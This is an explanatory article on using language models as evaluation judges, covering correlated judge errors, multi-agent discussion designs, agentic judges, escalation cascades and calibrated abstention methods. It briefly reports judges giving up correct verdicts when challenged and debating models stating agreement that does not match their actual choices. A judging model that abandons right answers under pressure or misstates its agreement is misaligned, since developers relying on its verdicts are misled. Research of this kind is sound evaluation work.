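Newer models still make the same mistakes as each other. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares three recent language-model judges with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On the 84 most confident errors of one decision model, Jev, the language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the corresponding figures were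 86.5% and 48%. Some of these may not be real errors, since the human raters may have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out. Combining the judges into a jury was never significantly more accurate than using the best single judge.

### Letting the judges discuss

Voting discards the judges' reasons. If only one of three judges notices that the story in the earlier example takes place in Minecraft, the other two outvote it. In a discussion, it could point them to the last line of the story.

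In *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early system of this kind, judges with different personas discuss a response before they score it. According to the survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), the discussion improved correlation with human judgments by roughly 10 to 16% over a single judge. Giving every judge the same role description could make the results worse. As with the SAMRE debates that Burleigh re-tested, the comparison with a single judge doesn't show how much of the gain came from the discussion.

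Designs differ in what each judge reads. In *Judging with Many Minds* (2025), a critic reads the first judge's verdict, with a prompt that encourages it to give a different one. The two continue to exchange arguments, and the first judge's last verdict is the one that counts. Encouraging disagreement is risky, because when Dutta and Moharir challenged judges' verdicts, the judges gave up right ones almost as readily as wrong ones.

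In *CollabEval* (2026), three judges each independently give a verdict, a confidence level and their reasons. If they agree, the process ends. Otherwise, they read each other's reasons and respond in rounds. The discussion ends when they reach a consensus, when no verdict has changed since the previous round, or when they reach a fixed limit on rounds. In the last two cases, a final judge reads the whole record and decides.

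Judges can reach a consensus because one adopts another's answer without being given a better argument. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) treats stopping at consensus as a failure mode. Its alternative uses labelled examples to determine which answers are still plausible, and stops when only one is left. This happened for 98.2% of mathematics questions but only 52.6% of engineering questions.

When judges' verdicts stop changing, it may only mean that the judges aren't influencing one another. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) had groups of two or three models debate 50 political and social questions. In 92 to 97% of comparisons, a model ended with the option it had chosen at the start. Their stated agreement was much less stable. The models reported strong agreement in 71 to 96% of replies when instructed to be friendly, and in 10 to 19% when instructed to be hostile.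 A stopping rule should therefore compare verdicts rather than rely on whether the judges say they agree. These opinion questions had no right answer, though, and models might change their answers more often when someone points out a checkable mistake.

A fixed limit is simple but wastes calls on cases the judges have already settled. Stopping at the right time doesn't guarantee a good verdict. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains a model to decide when a debate should end and to give the final answer. When this model decided only when to stop and an ordinary language-model judge chose the answer, accuracy was 2 to 5 points lower on four of five question sets and unchanged on the fifth.

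### Why discussion alone may not improve accuracy

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that discussion helps. In the paper's model, an agent gives each possible answer a weight, and its chance of choosing an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. In each round, the agent sees the others' answers and adds one to an answer's weight for each agent that gave it.

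Let p be the agent's chance of giving the right answer and W its total weight, so the right answer has weight pW. Suppose the agent sees n answers, and each is right with probability p on average. It can expect to add pn to the weight of the right answer and n to the total. Its expected chance of being right in the next round is then

(pW + pn) / (W + n) = p

A single discussion can make an agent more or less likely to choose the right answer, but on average these changes cancel out. This makes the agent's probability of choosing the right answer a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. The agents also become more alike because they add the same answers to their weights, so a vote after the discussion probably gains less than a vote before it.

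The experiments fit this account. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven datasets, then discussed them for two, three or five rounds under three designs. The table shows average accuracy, and its last column uses the best of the nine combinations of design and number of rounds.

| Model | One agent | Vote of five, no discussion | Best result after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
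| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

The result assumes that the agents are about equally accurate and that they count answers without weighing the reasons for them. If right answers come with more persuasive arguments, discussion can raise accuracy. To show how much this could matter, Choi and colleagues tested an artificial version in which agents never abandon a right answer, which raised Qwen's average to as much as 83.6%. A practical version, in which agents keep an answer that matches the majority, reached about 76%, still slightly below the plain vote. Giving the agents different personas also helped on medical questions, where the best discussion scored 84.2% and the vote 82.4%, but the vote was still ahead on school mathematics.

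Only one of the seven datasets, HH-RLHF, resembles judging. Its task is to predict which of two responses people preferred, and several discussions beat the vote, by up to 4.3 points with Llama. But all the scores were close to 50%, roughly what guessing would give, so these models could hardly do the task. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether discussion helps competent judges. Discussion seems most likely to help when one judge can quote evidence that the others overlooked, and least likely when the judges only exchange overall impressions.

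### Five agentic judges on three benchmarks

A survey by You and colleagues compares a wider range of multi-step designs. They collected published scores for five agentic judges and ran public code to fill in missing scores. TIR-Judge runs code while it judges. Agentic Reward Model adds correctness checks to a preference score. Multi-Agent Verification adds up approvals from judges that each examine one aspect of the response. VerifiAgent and Themis use tools. The other three judges in the table reason before they answer but run no separate checks. Each benchmark consists of pairs of responses, so guessing would score about 50%.

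| Judge | Agentic | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Yes | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Agentic Reward Model | Yes | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | Yes | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| VerifiAgent | Yes | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis | Yes | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| Think-RM | No | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |
| RRM | No | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| RM-R1 | No | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |

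Only TIR-Judge does well on all three benchmarks, though it scores slightly below two of the ordinary judges on JudgeBench. Four of the five agentic judges score near or below chance on that benchmark.

The table shows that an agentic design can't make up for a weak judge, but the comparison isn't a controlled test of extra steps. The judges differ in underlying model and training, and no agentic judge is compared with a single-pass version of itself. The benchmarks also supply everything the judge needs in the prompt, so a judge gains little by finding evidence elsewhere, which is the main reason to build an agentic one.

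### Choosing which responses get more steps

Since many verdicts are stable and right after one call, it makes sense to save the extra steps for the others. Escalation, also called a cascade, runs a cheap pass on every response and sends only some of them to a more expensive procedure. Let e be the share that it sends on, a₁ the cheap judge's accuracy on those responses, and a₂ the accuracy of the expensive procedure on the same responses. Then

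change in overall accuracy = e × (a₂ − a₁)

A good trigger finds responses on which a₁ is low. It can use the judge's stated confidence, disagreement between runs, or the margin between the judge's two most likely verdicts.

Stated confidence takes the least compute to obtain, because the judge can report it in the same call as its verdict. It is also the least reliable, since Dutta and Moharir's judges reported high confidence even in verdicts they later reversed.

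Checking for disagreement takes at least two calls per response but doesn't rely on the judge's self-assessment. In Kohli's data, the nine-judge panel was right on 90.9% of items when it was unanimous and 63.1% when it was not. The disputed items contained about 250 of the panel's 280 errors, but they made up 68% of all items, so escalating only those would have saved little. Repeated runs of one judge flag fewer cases. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on each of 50 comparisons between two models, with sampling off, and the verdict varied on ten of the comparisons. The same model won overall in every run, so escalation would have been unnecessary if the aim was only to name the better model.

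Neither kind of disagreement reveals errors that the judge makes every time. Llama 3 8B, the consistent but lenient judge in Tiwari's test, would almost never trigger an escalation.

The margin is the gap between the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible verdicts. A split of 51% to 49% is narrow, and 95% to 5% is wide. One call can be enough to measure the margin, but not every provider reveals these probabilities. They are also only a rough guide to whether a verdict is right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* measured how often Jev's confidence was higher for a right verdict than for a wrong one, which would be 50% of the time by guessing. The result was 57 to 70% on six of the seven datasets with graded scales and 49% on the seventh.

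Even a good trigger achieves little if the second judge repeats the first one's errors. That study also simulated cascades that kept the decision models' confident verdicts and sent the rest to one of the vendors' cheaper language models. The best cascade beat the best single judge by only 2.7 points, even when the researchers used the right answers to choose the threshold. However, on seven of nine datasets, a cascade that started with Jev matched the best language-model judge for less than half the cost. Calling a language model for every criterion cost at least 29 times as much as running Jev.

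Escalating only hard cases to a similar judge is therefore mainly a way to save money. To make verdicts more accurate, the second stage probably needs something the first lacked, such as a reference answer, a test it can run, a confirmed flaw or a human expert.

### Localize-Then-Decide

A judge that picks the best of many responses divides its probability among all of them, which makes its confidence harder to interpret. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how often a stricter confidence threshold led to worse agreement with people than a looser one. For Qwen 2.5 72B choosing between summaries, this happened in 14% of comparisons with five candidates and 34% with twenty. If confidence were unrelated to agreement with people, the figure would be about 50%.

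Their method splits the decision in two, and sets both parts using calibration questions that people have already judged.

1. **Make a shortlist.** For each calibration question, find the rank that the judge gave to the response people preferred. Then choose a shortlist length k that covers enough of these ranks. With 99 questions and a tolerated miss rate α of 10%, k is the 90th-smallest rank. If that is 3, the judge keeps its top three responses to every new question.
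2. **Decide or abstain.** The judge accepts its first choice only if that choice leads the rest of the shortlist by a large enough margin. To set the margin, start with a very strict one and loosen it for as long as an upper confidence limit on the error rate stays below a second tolerance, ε. This error rate covers only the accepted calibration questions whose shortlist contains the response that people preferred.

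The result is a guarantee about the cases that the judge accepts:

P(judge agrees with people, given that it accepts) ≥ (1 − ε)(1 − α)

If both tolerances are 10%, agreement should be at least 81%. An unlucky calibration sample can break the guarantee, so it holds only with a chosen level of confidence, which was 90% in the experiments. It also assumes that new questions resemble the calibration questions, that people have a single preferred response, and that the shortlist is at least as reliable when the margin is wide. The researchers checked the last assumption on their data but did not prove it. The guarantee is an average over accepted cases, so it does not apply to any particular verdict.

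Li, Zhou and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with ten candidates per question. GPT-OSS-120B, their strongest judge, agreed with people on 54 to 60% of questions when it had to answer all of them. With the two-stage method, it accepted 64 to 72% of questions and met the 81% target in at least 95% of 1,000 random splits of the data. With the corresponding one-stage method, it accepted 50 to 58% and met the target in 72 to 79% of the splits.

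Agreement on accepted questions was 88 to 90%, so the method was stricter than the target required. Abstaining can't explain all of the gains. On the summaries, accepting 70% of the questions with 89% agreement gives about 62 right choices per 100 questions. The judge got only 58 right when it answered them all, so it must also have chosen better from the shortlist than from all ten candidates.

The researchers also compared triggers. With every judge they report, the method accepted the most questions when it used a margin based on KL divergence, a measure of how much probability distributions differ. Agreement between votes came second, about three points behind, and a plain probability margin came third. All three require more than one call, because the method runs the judge five times, with different examples of human preferences in the prompt each time.

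In the cascaded version, questions that a small model declines go to a larger one. Five such cascades accepted 74 to 81% of the questions and still met the target in more than 90% of the splits. The paper states that the three-model cascades use the largest model for fewer than 30% of cases, but that figure omits the questions that the largest model receives and declines. In the cascade that accepted 81%, about 42% of all questions reached the largest model, including the 19% that it declined. Someone would have to judge those another way.

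### A budget for 1,000 responses

Suppose a developer has 1,000 responses to judge as pass or fail. Each call takes ten seconds, and the provider allows 50 calls at once. In the escalation rows, the 200 most contested responses go through three more calls, which list the flaws, check them and score the response again.

| Procedure | Calls | Wait for one response | Time for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
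| One pass | 1,000 | 10 s | 3 min 20 s |
| Five votes | 5,000 | 10 s | 16 min 40 s |
| Three votes, two more if they split | about 3,540 | 10 or 20 s | about 12 min |
| Two steps for every response | 2,000 | 20 s | 6 min 40 s |
| Escalation by margin after one pass | 1,600 | 10 or 40 s | 5 min 20 s |
| Escalation by disagreement between two passes | 2,600 | 10 or 40 s | 8 min 40 s |

The third row assumes the judge gives its usual verdict 90% of the time. The waits for escalated responses assume a threshold set in advance, because ranking the responses to find the most contested 20% would have to wait until the first pass had finished.

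Five votes on a single response can run at the same time, so they take no longer than one, but voting is the slowest option for the whole batch. Steps that depend on each other can't run in parallel, so an escalated response takes four times as long as the others, even though the batch finishes sooner than with voting. This delay matters little for an overnight evaluation but a lot for a judge that has to approve a chatbot's reply before the user sees it. Later calls also tend to have longer prompts because they include the flaw list, so they use more compute than the number of calls suggests.

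Whether escalation is worth it depends on how many errors it fixes. In an invented example, suppose the single pass gets 800 of the 1,000 verdicts right, and half of its 200 errors are among the 200 contested responses. If three extra calls raise accuracy on the contested responses from 50% to 70%, 40 more verdicts are right, and overall accuracy rises by four points. With the margin trigger, this takes 600 extra calls, or 15 per additional right verdict. If five votes on every response gained two points, each additional right verdict would take 200 extra calls.

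The advantage shrinks quickly if the later steps tend to make the same mistakes as the first pass. At 55% accuracy on the contested responses, escalation raises overall accuracy by one point and takes 60 calls per additional correct verdict. Below 50%, it makes the results worse. The developer can measure accuracy on the contested responses by having people label a sample of them.

Escalation also doesn't correct the other 100 errors, since they are among the 800 responses on which the judge seemed sure. A person who read a random 50 of those responses would expect to find about six wrong verdicts. If there were many more, the trigger would be missing too many errors.
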